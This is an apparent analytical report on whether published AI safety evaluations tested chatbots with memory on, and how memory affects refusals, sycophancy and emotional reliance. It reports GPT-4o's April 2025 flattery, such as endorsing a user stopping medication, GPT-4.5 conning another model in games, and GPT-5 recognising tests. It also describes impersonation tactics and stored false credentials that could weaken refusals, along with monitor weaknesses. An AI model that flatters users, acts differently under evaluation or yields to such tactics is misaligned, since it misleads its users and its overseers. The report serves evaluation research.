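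OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 with games between language models. In one, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 persuaded GPT-4o to pay in 57% of games, more often than any other model tested, partly because its strategy of asking for two or three dollars was effective. In another, GPT-4.5 tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word in 72% of games. OpenAI did not indicate that GPT-4.5 received a personal history of its target in either game.

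OpenAI recognised the limitation, writing that real-world persuasion risks depend on how content is "personalized, distributed at scale, and presented to people over time", and that influence operations on its platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. It was reconsidering how to test for these risks. Chat-history memory personalises content over time, so a better persuasion test would probably have needed memory on.

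Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the o3 card under a new version of the framework, which no longer tracked persuasion. As a result, the capability chapter no longer covered the category that most needed testing with memory on. That same month, ChatGPT began to build profiles of its paying users. Nothing in the cards links the two decisions, and the timing may be a coincidence.

### Claude, Gemini and the newer OpenAI models

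These findings don't apply to Claude or Gemini, which have their own cards. Google also publishes frontier safety reports on severe risks. Search results for "memory" in these documents don't show how a model behaves with a user's stored profile if they concern Anthropic's memory tool or Gemini's long context window.

Whether the tests had memory on matters more for OpenAI's newer models. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High only in biology and chemistry. In August 2026 it released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and treated both as High in cybersecurity as well as in those two areas. If memory affects hacking ability or the safeguards against hacking, the effect now applies to models that OpenAI considers more dangerous.

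The August card also distinguishes the new versions from the July versions, which remained in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. Since OpenAI already states which version each product uses, it could add the memory setting in the same sentence. Readers can't tell from the High rating alone whether OpenAI has started testing with memory on.

### Whether memory would raise the scores

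The simplest argument against checking whether these tests had memory on is that memory contains so little. Khemani's ChatGPT profile was roughly 3,000 words, and notes about holidays would not help a model answer a hard virology question.

Someone with a long and harmful project doesn't need the memory feature, because they can keep a file of notes and paste it into each new conversation. The file would work better than ChatGPT's memory, since they could choose what went into it and keep exact details. ChatGPT's memory is written by a background process that keeps the gist and sometimes records events that never happened. A careful criminal would probably turn memory off, because it stores a summary of their plans on a company's servers.

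Recalling earlier conversations also adds less if a model can handle many tasks at once. Two SecureBio virologists spent about 10 hours trying to get dangerous help from ChatGPT agent. They found that they could "stack" tasks more effectively than with earlier models, combining background knowledge, experimental design and practical advice in a single request.

OpenAI also gives its test models advantages. A helpful-only model with tools and a dozen attempts should usually outperform the model users get, with or without a memory profile, though not always. On SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the normal version of GPT-5's reasoning model scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. SecureBio saw few or no refusals on these tests, so refusals weren't lowering the normal version's score. The two versions dated from different weeks in July, and the card doesn't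 explain the gap. This result is a reason to be careful about assuming that a test setup expected to be stronger leaves a comfortable margin for the effects of memory.

The main argument for testing with memory on is that OpenAI expects someone trying to cause biological harm with its models to have to keep probing them over "weeks or months". The tests are much shorter. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only ChatGPT agent, and the novices in another study had an hour per quiz. Nobody in these studies used the product long enough to build up the kind of profile that a months-long project would leave.

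The same seven experts thought that ChatGPT agent would be most useful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still lack practical skill and judgment, and the model made errors that could set someone back by months. The experts saw the real threat as a resourceful, persistent novice. That person would also gain the most from memory, because he may not know which details to write down, and a background process records some of them for him. The process would also save the model's errors, so the help would be unreliable.

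How much information memory contains also depends on its design. The argument that memory holds only short notes works for ChatGPT's 2025 profile, but less well for a chatbot that searches old conversations and retrieves whole passages, as Claude did from August 2025. A user of that system could recover a detailed answer from a month ago without having saved it.

Memory may also affect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, found that GPT-5's reasoning model sometimes realised it was being tested and adjusted its approach. In one run it correctly named the exact test. A conversation with no history may be one clue that it is a test, and a profile full of dinner plans and work complaints would make it look more like ordinary use. This is speculative, and METR doesn't appear to have been worried about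 GPT-5 in particular. An automated review of 789 runs produced no clear evidence that the model was hiding its abilities.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about capability. A stored profile probably adds little to what a model can do with good tools and a patient user, who can supply their own notes. This is still a guess, but running an existing test once with memory on could measure the effect.

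### Why safeguards are more exposed

The arguments above are about what a model can do when it tries to help. For the public, it matters just as much whether safeguards stop it from helping. Even a perfect capability test of a helpful-only model with memory on couldn't show this, because the model has no refusals for memory to weaken.

GPT-5 has several layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to refuse or to answer only in general terms, and the other layers have to catch any unsafe responses it still gives. OpenAI tested the model's training with difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. GPT-5's reasoning model responded safely to 92.1% of them, compared with 87.9% for ChatGPT agent.

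Memory could plausibly change these numbers, because people often try to get past a refusal by pretending to be someone else. In a separate exercise, 25 testers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and security tried to get help planning violent attacks. OpenAI listed posing as an authority figure among their common tactics. Without memory, an impostor has to make the false claim in the same conversation as the request, where the model can assess the two together, but a credential stored from an earlier conversation removes that check.

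The note's position may also matter, because OpenAI trains its models to follow the system prompt when it conflicts with a user's message. Willison and Rehberger both found that ChatGPT's memory notes are in the system prompt, so a user's claim to be a toxicologist ends up in the text that the model is trained to give the most weight. The model may well distinguish a note about the user from an order from OpenAI. But the published tests of this training use direct conflicts, such as a user asking for a password that the system prompt tells the model to protect. They don't include a false fact about the user that the software has put in the system prompt.

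Memory could also make a model more careful. If a profile showed that someone had spent a month asking about ways to hurt a neighbour, a model might refuse a chemistry question it would normally answer. A test that compares refusals with memory on and off would detect an increase or a decrease.

A second layer runs outside the model. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology and passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. According to OpenAI, this system scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final output on every turn. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower model caught 84% of the dangerous content. In an earlier simulation for o3, a similar monitor missed four of 309 unsafe conversations, although OpenAI noted that real attackers would change tactics once the monitor blocked them.

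This layer should be less sensitive to memory than the model's own refusals, since it checks the content of the answer, and a dangerous protocol is still dangerous if the user claims to be a toxicologist. A project broken into harmless-looking pieces is harder to catch, because a monitor that checks one turn at a time may pass every piece. Memory doesn't obviously make that worse. The user could assemble the pieces himself without it, and if he asks the model to assemble them from its notes, the finished answer still goes through the monitor, which gives OpenAI a chance to catch it.

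OpenAI's automated systems and human reviewers also look across conversations for accounts that seek help with biological weapons, and they try to recognise banned users who return under another name. When OpenAI sent two days of its testers' traffic through this process, reviewers found and banned every active tester. A user who spreads a project over several weeks gives reviewers more activity to detect.

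So the model's refusals are the weak point. A made-up job stored in a user's profile might not fool the monitor or the reviewers, but if it made the model refuse less often, they would have more to catch. FAR.AI, a research group that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, had already warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure. Still, a made-up job is a weaker tool than an attack that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found could get past every layer of GPT-5's defences. OpenAI was patching that vulnerability when it published the system card.

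### The evidence OpenAI gave on harm across conversations

In the system cards for both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI considered whether someone could combine harmless information "across sessions" into something dangerous, and judged the risk to be low. This is the closest the cards come to addressing memory and misuse.

The evidence was a study of beginners. In its main phase, people with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, took two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents. They could use search engines for one quiz, and both search engines and ChatGPT agent for the other. On the first topic, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the second, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with.

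OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect. The results make one unlikely but do less to rule out a moderate effect. If the two groups on the first topic are treated as independent, the margins of error range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

The study is even weaker evidence about harm across sessions. Participants had at least a day to get to know the agent, and then each quiz lasted an hour. They had no project to continue from week to week, and the card describes no test of whether information from one conversation helped in another. The agent also launched with memory off. It's reasonable to conclude from this study that a beginner doesn't learn much from the agent in an hour, but OpenAI's threat model is about people who keep working for months.

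The GPT-5 card repeats the judgment in almost the same words and cites "our novice uplift safeguard test", but it describes no new study of beginners, so OpenAI seems to have relied on the agent's results. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT was already building profiles of many of its users from past conversations. OpenAI had first made this judgment about harm across sessions for a product without memory, and it didn't explain why the judgment still applied to a product with memory.

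The agent card's account of expert testing is better evidence, though OpenAI didn't cite it on this point. Sixteen testers with biosafety-relevant doctorates tried to get as much dangerous information as they could. They could attach several conversations to one submission if they thought the conversations were unsafe "taken together", so the exercise did test whether someone could assemble harmful information from separate chats. Of 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds, and the company either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was permissible. Because the testers kept track of the information themselves, the exercise covers a determined person who takes notes, but not a model whose willingness to help has changed because of what it has stored.

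OpenAI could fill that gap with material it already has. Besides the experts' prompts, it keeps a set of risky biology questions that resemble real traffic, on which GPT-5's reasoning model responded safely 95.7% of the time. It could run both sets with an empty memory, an ordinary profile, and a profile containing a false credential. If the scores barely changed, there would be little reason to worry about memory's effect on refusals in biology. A drop of several points would mean that the published figures overstate how safely ChatGPT responds to people who have memory on.

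## Checking whether behaviour tests had memory on

The memory setting probably matters more for propensity tests than for tests of virology or hacking. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have published propensity tests on flattery, replies to people in crisis, and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to a chatbot.

### OpenAI's warning about dependence

In August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o system card warned that users could come to depend on a model that remembers details. Most of OpenAI's users didn't have memory yet, and free users got it four weeks later.

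The warning rested on a few remarks from early testing, in which people spoke to the model as if they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought the remarks seemed harmless but wanted to know how such feelings develop over longer periods. It also suggested that a chatbot might reduce people's need for human company, which could help lonely people but damage healthy relationships. OpenAI gave no figures, and much of the passage is about GPT-4o's human-sounding voice.

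OpenAI promised to study emotional reliance further. A useful study would take months, because people don't become dependent on a chatbot in one exchange. OpenAI could follow one group with memory on and another with it off, and compare how often people in each group turn to ChatGPT when they might have called a friend. By the following spring it had such research on emotional reliance under way, but it acknowledged in its post-mortem of a release that had gone wrong that the research was not yet part of the checks a model had to pass before release.

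### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI gave chat-history memory to paying users outside Europe. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day.

The updated model flattered people and agreed with things it should have questioned. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects user-reported examples. ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick" and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT was insisting they were a divine messenger.

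OpenAI monitored the reaction over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. On 2 May it published a detailed post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI traced the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate a reply highly because it agrees with them, so the signal probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

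No test blocked the update. OpenAI admitted that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy", and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

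Those users were in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of accounts and compares the results. They were real customers, so many presumably had memory on, with months of notes stored. But OpenAI judged the test by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a flattering reply can do well on all of these. Without a separate score for sycophancy, the test was little use for catching it, even among users with memory on.

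### Whether memory caused it

On 10 April, OpenAI switched on chat-history memory, which builds profiles automatically, for millions of people. Two weeks later, ChatGPT was telling them what they wanted to hear. The timing makes memory an obvious possible cause. The post-mortem doesn't mention the launch, but it connects memory with the failure in two ways.

One statement concerns how OpenAI trained the model. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" once they were combined. This would apply to some degree even to a user with nothing stored.

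The other concerns what ChatGPT had stored about people. OpenAI had seen user memory make the effects of sycophancy worse "in some cases", but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. It didn't describe the cases, say how many there were, or explain what "no evidence" meant. OpenAI may have compared accounts with memory on and off and found little difference, which would be reassuring. Or it may not have made the comparison yet, since the post came out only eight days after the rollout began.

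Chat-history memory was probably not the main cause of the flattery. It had been running with the earlier GPT-4o for two weeks before the update, and OpenAI responded by restoring that model. The post-mortem describes no change to the memory feature as part of the fix. If profiles alone had produced the flattery, much of it should have remained after the old model was restored.

Memory could still have made sycophancy worse for particular people. Suppose the veterinary nurse's profile records that she wants to open her own clinic and hates being told it's risky. A model trained to please could use this to tell her what she wants to hear, whereas one trained to disagree when necessary could still point out that her budget doesn't add up. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the post-mortem doesn't contain the data to confirm it.

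OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user ratings look good. It didn't say whether the new tests would run with memory on. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's reviewers complained that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported "meaningful improvements" in GPT-5 on both sycophancy and emotional reliance, but gave no figures for either.

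### The October 2025 scores for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, one from 15 August and an update released on 3 October. It introduces a test for emotional reliance, a risk OpenAI had raised 14 months earlier, and a "mental health" test for conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that don't break OpenAI's policies.

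| Test | 15 August model | 3 October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507* | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273* | 0.926 |

The asterisks mean that the tests didn't exist when the August model came out. OpenAI later ran them on that model, which broke policy in about half of the emotional-reliance cases and nearly three-quarters of the mental-health cases.

OpenAI built the tests around situations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the failure rates are not representative of normal traffic. Choosing cases this way also tends to favour the next model. Even a new model of equal ability would probably score better, because some of its mistakes would occur in situations the tests don't cover. Part of the improvement could come from this effect.

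The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, thought the jump from 27% to 92% looked like overfitting, in which a model learns to do well on a particular test without improving as much elsewhere. He pointed to the smaller gains that human experts had found. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, physicians and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones than from GPT-4o.

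On the automated mental-health test, failures fell by about 90% between August and October. The experts, who used GPT-4o as the baseline, found a much smaller drop. The different baselines make this gap harder to explain. OpenAI says GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at handling mental health emergencies in August, so the experts should have found a larger drop. They judged different conversations, could object to replies that broke no policy, and disagreed with one another up to 29% of the time. The model very likely improved, but by less than the automated scores suggest.

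OpenAI's addendum doesn't mention memory, so none of this shows what happens with memory on. The omission matters most for emotional reliance, because OpenAI had itself named remembered details as a possible cause. A model with no memory of a user might respond well when she says she prefers it to her friends. If her profile contained a year of late-night conversations, the same remark might get a warmer or more careful reply.

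The people at risk are also likely to have a lot stored in memory. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which Platformer calculated was about 1.2 million people. Someone attached to a chatbot probably talks to it often, which fills their profile quickly. A test on an empty account would not reproduce the conditions in which most of them use ChatGPT.

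Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that context from past conversations might give ChatGPT a better sense of how and why a person was struggling. He said that "in the future" OpenAI wanted its models to "be good at including information from the model memory". His remarks make it less likely that the October scores already measured how well the models used memory.

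### Simulated users and a test with names

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) includes a more realistic test. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the model, and what the user writes next depends on the model's last reply. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.999 for mental health, 0.963 for emotional reliance and 0.913 for self-harm.

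These tests can show whether a model gets worse as a conversation goes on. They don't show what happens when a user closes the conversation and comes back the next day, unless the simulated user also has a stored history, and OpenAI doesn't describe one. OpenAI says it ran its separate fixed-prompt tests on "the base model, without system-level safeguards". A model run this way normally has no user profile attached, so the fixed-prompt tests probably ran without memory.

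The new model's emotional-reliance score was lower than the previous model's 0.995, but the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI later checked this result in online experiments with real users and saw no increase in undesirable replies. Some of those users must have had memory on, so this is weak evidence that the new model didn't behave much worse for them than the old one. It can't show whether either model behaves worse with memory than without, because OpenAI didn't report separate results for users with memory on and users with it off.

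The card's bias test comes closer to isolating the effect of a personal detail. A user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale." OpenAI runs more than 600 difficult prompts with typically male and typically female names, and GPT-4o rates whether the replies differ in harmfully stereotyped ways. After adjustment for prompt difficulty, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.0101, which was not meaningfully different from the scores of its two predecessors.

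OpenAI could turn this into a memory test by storing the name in a profile instead of having the user give it in the conversation, and leaving the rest of the test unchanged. It could then replace the name with a job, an illness or a dislike of criticism.

### Claude's instructions about dependence

Anthropic reported testing Claude's memory on wellbeing topics before releasing it to individual subscribers in October 2025. Around the launch, users circulated instructions that Claude had begun receiving along with its memories. Mowshowitz quotes them at length, and they give some idea of what Anthropic was worried about.

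Under one instruction, Claude must never apply memories that discourage honest feedback or constructive criticism, including a user's preference for excessive praise. If the nurse's memory summary recorded that she hates hearing her clinic is risky, Claude would have to ignore that when she asked about her budget. The rule is sensible because it directly addresses the way memory could make sycophancy worse, and Mowshowitz loved it.

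Mowshowitz disliked the instruction that Claude be especially careful not to let users develop "emotional attachment to, dependence on, or inappropriate familiarity with Claude". Claude was to keep a professional emotional distance, avoid mirroring emotions, and watch for "dependency indicators". He said these included remarks as ordinary as "talking to you helps".

Mowshowitz thought that the instruction would spoil many harmless conversations and that it was based on the false claim that Claude "can only serve as an AI assistant". He also saw little need for it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least sycophantic models, Anthropic's customers differed from OpenAI's, and Claude limited the length of conversations. If Anthropic still saw a risk, he wanted it to scan chats with a classifier rather than change Claude's behaviour. He conceded that people inside the company knew more than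 he did and that disaster was unlikely either way.

His complaint about the indicators is convincing. Someone who says that talking helps is usually being polite, and a chatbot that turns distant in response could hurt a lonely person. His argument that the problem barely exists is weaker. It relies on Sonnet 4.5's general record on sycophancy, but a model may be more sycophantic with people it has notes on than with strangers. Capping conversation length also protects users less when memory lets the relationship continue in the next conversation. Anthropic had also said that its tests with memory found responses that needed work.

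Anthropic could have settled much of this by reporting how often Claude encouraged dependence with memory on, before and after it added the instruction. A high rate beforehand would have justified accepting some awkward conversations. The instruction may be one of the "targeted adjustments" that Anthropic reported making after its tests, but Anthropic didn't say so.

### Anthropic's wellbeing tests

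In December 2025 Anthropic published a much fuller set of scores. Some tests use a single message about suicide or self-harm, and others use a longer conversation. In the hardest tests, a newer Claude model continues a real user's conversation with an older one from the middle. The newer model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, so it has to recover from the older model's mistakes. The figures below are percentages of appropriate responses, and a dash means Anthropic's text gives no figure for that model.

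| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations | Continuing old chats about distress | Continuing old chats, scored for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 97.2 | 56 | 36 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.3 | – | – | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 | 10 |

The four models score nearly the same on single messages, but Opus 4.1 falls far behind its successors in conversations. Tests without any history can therefore miss large differences between models, which is a good reason to want the same tests run with a memory profile.

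The sycophancy scores in the last column are low even for the newest models, although these models did very well on another of Anthropic's sycophancy tests. In that test, a Claude model plays out a worrying scenario with the model under test over dozens of exchanges, and another model grades the transcript. Lower scores are better on this test, and the three newer models scored 70–85% below the older one. Anthropic attributes the poor results with old chats to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, to a degree that users can find excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

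Anthropic also selected the old chats broadly rather than choosing ones with bad replies, so some may have contained little to correct. Even so, a model that avoids flattery in a new chat may continue flattering if the text it is given already contains flattery. A memory summary is shorter than a transcript, and Claude doesn't read it as its own words, so its effect is probably weaker, though these results don't show by how much.

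Anthropic doesn't mention memory in the December post. It ran the suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt, to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. That was reasonable for studying the model, but it almost certainly excluded memory, along with the instructions Anthropic had added to control memory's risks. Anthropic mentions omitting the system prompt only in the part on suicide and self-harm, so the setup for the sycophancy tests is less certain.

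Anthropic's 2026 results show how much the missing text can matter. The model shared by Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reported that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer site, had largely fixed this and some child-safety problems. It again found that the prompt's safety instructions improved the model's behaviour when it tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai. If instructions placed before a conversation can improve a model's behaviour, notes about the user placed there could plausibly shift the scores too, for better or worse. Testing on claude.ai is a step towards measuring this, provided the test accounts have memory switched on and memories stored.

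Outsiders can read only part of what Claude receives, including the core system prompts, which Anthropic publishes. The Korean page for the September 2026 prompt, *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (Anthropic, 2026), has no rule about dependence on Claude in its wellbeing section. According to an AI-written comparison reported by Willison (2026) in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, this version dropped rules against inviting people to continue a conversation and against repeating that Claude was willing to talk.

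The memory instructions of October 2025 may still be in use. When Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published page, it replied that its core prompt is followed by unpublished blocks for individual features, including "memory system notes". Claude was describing its own input, so the reply could be wrong in places. If it is right, Anthropic doesn't publish the instructions most relevant to memory, and outsiders can't check whether Claude still watches for dependency indicators.

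### What to look for in Google's cards

Google's model cards need a separate check, because the results for ChatGPT and Claude don't cover Gemini. The relevant figure is a score for sycophancy or emotional reliance, measured in the Gemini app with past-chat memory on and a realistic chat history. A score from the model alone would not show how memory affects behaviour, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests have the same gap.

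Outsiders can also test for sycophancy. Anthropic has released Petri, a version of its automated audit that anyone can use to compare models from different companies. In Anthropic's own comparison in November 2025, its 4.5 models did better than all the other frontier models it tested. A tester could run the same scenarios with and without an invented user profile in the model's input. This would show how a model responds to personal notes, but not how well the app writes them.

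### OpenAI's safety summaries

In its August 2025 post on people in distress, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. It was also researching how to make them hold across separate conversations, so that someone who mentioned suicide in one chat would still get an appropriate response after starting another.

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A safety summary is a short, factual note written by a model trained for safety reasoning when a conversation contains signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. For now, the summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says they are not meant for personalisation or long-term memory, so test results for them don't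 show how ordinary memory behaves.

Tests with memory on address a danger that ordinary tests miss. If a nurse asks in June how much of a sedative is too much, the question looks routine, particularly if her saved profile lists her job. If she had written in May that she didn't want to go on living, the same question would call for a very different answer. A test that starts with the June question can't detect the problem, because the only warning sign is in the May conversation.

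OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. Across several conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, performance improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Within one long conversation, the gains were 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI didn't publish the rates before or after the change, so these percentages are ambiguous. If ChatGPT had responded safely in 40% of cases before the change, a relative gain of 50% would bring the rate to 60%, while a gain of 50 percentage points would bring it to 90%.

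Because no rate can exceed 100%, each gain across conversations limits how high the starting rate could have been. The table shows this maximum for each gain.

| Reported gain | Highest starting rate if relative | Highest starting rate if in points |
|---|---|---|
| 52%, harm to others | 66% | 48% |
| 39%, suicide and self-harm | 72% | 61% |

On either reading, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the harm-to-others cases and more than a quarter of those about suicide and self-harm. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had reported a score of 0.913 for the same model in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI made both tests difficult on purpose, and they used different cases and scoring, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the model looked fairly safe within one conversation but did much worse when the warning signs were spread over several.

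It is harder to tell what the gains show about memory, because OpenAI introduced the summaries together with new training in how to use context and reported only their combined effect. OpenAI also didn't say whether ordinary memory was on before the change. If it was on, the results show that ChatGPT's profile of a user didn't do enough to alert it to danger. If it was off, some of the improvement might have come from turning it on.

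OpenAI also had the summaries themselves scored in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. Because OpenAI gave only the average for factuality, readers can't tell how many summaries were badly wrong. If about two-thirds scored 4 and the rest 5, nearly all would be sound. If every summary scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would be badly wrong. The truth is probably much nearer the first case.

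A safety summary that wrongly recorded suicidal thoughts could make ChatGPT withhold a dose that the nurse needs for a dog, while one that played down a real threat could make ChatGPT less cautious than it should be. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in user preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries rarely make ordinary replies worse. It didn't report a test in which the user's profile makes the question about the sedative look professional but the safety summary makes it look like a warning sign.

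## Comparing answers with memory on and off

The companies' published scores don't show how much memory changes a chatbot's behaviour. To measure that, testers can ask the same model the same questions with different things in its memory and count the bad answers each time. Outside researchers have run many versions of this experiment since 2025, and their results range from no effect to almost total failure. Much of that variation comes from how they set up the test.

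### What to put in the memory

For the veterinary nurse who wants to open a clinic on a budget that doesn't add up, testers would first ask about the budget with memory empty. They would ask again with unrelated facts in memory, such as her diet and a holiday in Portugal, and a third time after adding the note about the clinic and her dislike of hearing that it's risky.

The comparison includes irrelevant facts because any extra text can change a model's answer. If the model judges the budget more leniently only when it has the note about the clinic, that note is the cause. If the fact about the holiday has the same effect, the cause is probably extra text in general, or having a profile at all.

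A chatbot with memory on but nothing stored may still receive instructions about how to use memories, and those instructions alone could change its answers. So testers should also run the questions with memory off.

Testers can take the stored facts from real people or invent them. Real histories contain the clutter of ordinary use, such as abandoned plans and questions asked for a friend, but they are private, and few people will share them. Invented histories take almost no effort to create, and testers can change one detail at a time, but the invented users may be much more one-sided than real ones. A good compromise is to have a simulated user chat with the bot for the equivalent of several weeks and let the company's own software write the profile. A developer could automate this, but outsiders would have to use ordinary accounts.

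### Pasted notes or the live product

The API doesn't include the consumer memory feature, so most researchers imitate it by pasting notes into the model's input, usually the system prompt. This lets them control exactly what the model reads, but it doesn't test how the product selects what to store and retrieve.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (September 2026) raises another problem and cites earlier work in which bare model calls and real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions gave different responses to identical prompts. A score from an imitation of the app is therefore better evidence about the model than about the app.

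Testing the live product is possible but awkward. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) asked ChatGPT users to share their saved memories and then paste fixed questions into their own accounts. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) instead created two accounts and tried to give each one political views. ChatGPT stored nothing until the researchers gave reasons for the views and answered its follow-up questions, and one memory took eight prompts to appear. Filling hundreds of accounts this way would take a lot of work.

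A live account can also change during the test, because the chatbot may remember the questions. After fifty questions about shaky business plans, the user's profile would show a strong interest in them. A developer could avoid this by copying an account that already has saved memories and using a fresh copy for each question.

### Grading the answers

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade. Open-ended answers, such as advice about a clinic, have no answer key, so researchers usually use another language model to grade them. They have to tell the grader whether the user was right, since agreeing with a user's sound budget isn't sycophancy. Ideally, they don't tell it what was in memory when the model answered, because that might lead it to find bias that isn't there.

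Some changes that memory causes are improvements. *ConMem* (2026) gives a grader the stored note and the answers with and without it, then asks whether the difference is useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. In the nurse's answer, including staffing costs she once discussed would be useful, but mentioning her holiday would be unnecessary. The drawback is that this grader can't be blind to the memory setting.

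### How many questions

Suppose the chatbot gives bad answers to 5% of the questions with memory off, and memory really doubles this to 10%. By convention, testers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call the test's power. They also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, which is the significance level. The number of questions they need in each condition is roughly

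n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.84 follows from the choice of 80% and 5%. Here the bracket comes to 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The answer is about 430 questions with memory off and the same number with memory on.

If memory doubled the failure rate from 5% to 10%, testers who compared only 100 answers in each condition would have about a 27% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would expect about 5 failures with memory off and 10 with it on, and random variation alone often produces a gap that large.

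The number depends heavily on the size of the effect, as the table shows for a failure rate of 5% with memory off.

| True failure rate with memory on | Questions needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 7% | about 2,200 |
| 10% | about 430 |
| 20% | about 70 |

Testers need fewer questions if they compare the answers to each question with memory on and off. If memory worsened 5% of the answers and never improved one, about 155 questions would be enough to detect the effect. But a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some will improve by chance and testers will need more questions than that.

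Grading errors further increase the number of questions needed. If the grader misses 20% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, true rates of 5% and 10% will be measured as 8.75% and 12.5%, and the test will need more than 1,000 questions per condition. Asking 43 questions ten times each provides less information than asking 430 different questions once, because a model that answers a question badly once is more likely to answer it badly again.

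Developers could easily run tests this large. OpenAI already uses more than 600 prompts to check whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's answers, and a memory test of that size could detect an increase from 5% to 10%.

### PersistBench, a collection of hard cases

The most worrying figures come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. It tested 18 models on 500 cases, each pairing a new question with 4 to 16 stored memories. Two hundred cases test for leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life affects the answer to an unrelated question. Another 200 test whether a stored belief sways an answer that should be neutral. The last 100 can't be answered well without memory, so they identify models that look safe because they ignore it.

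The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy. The researchers got these rates by searching for cases that make models fail, so the rates don't measure how often memory spoils answers in ordinary use.

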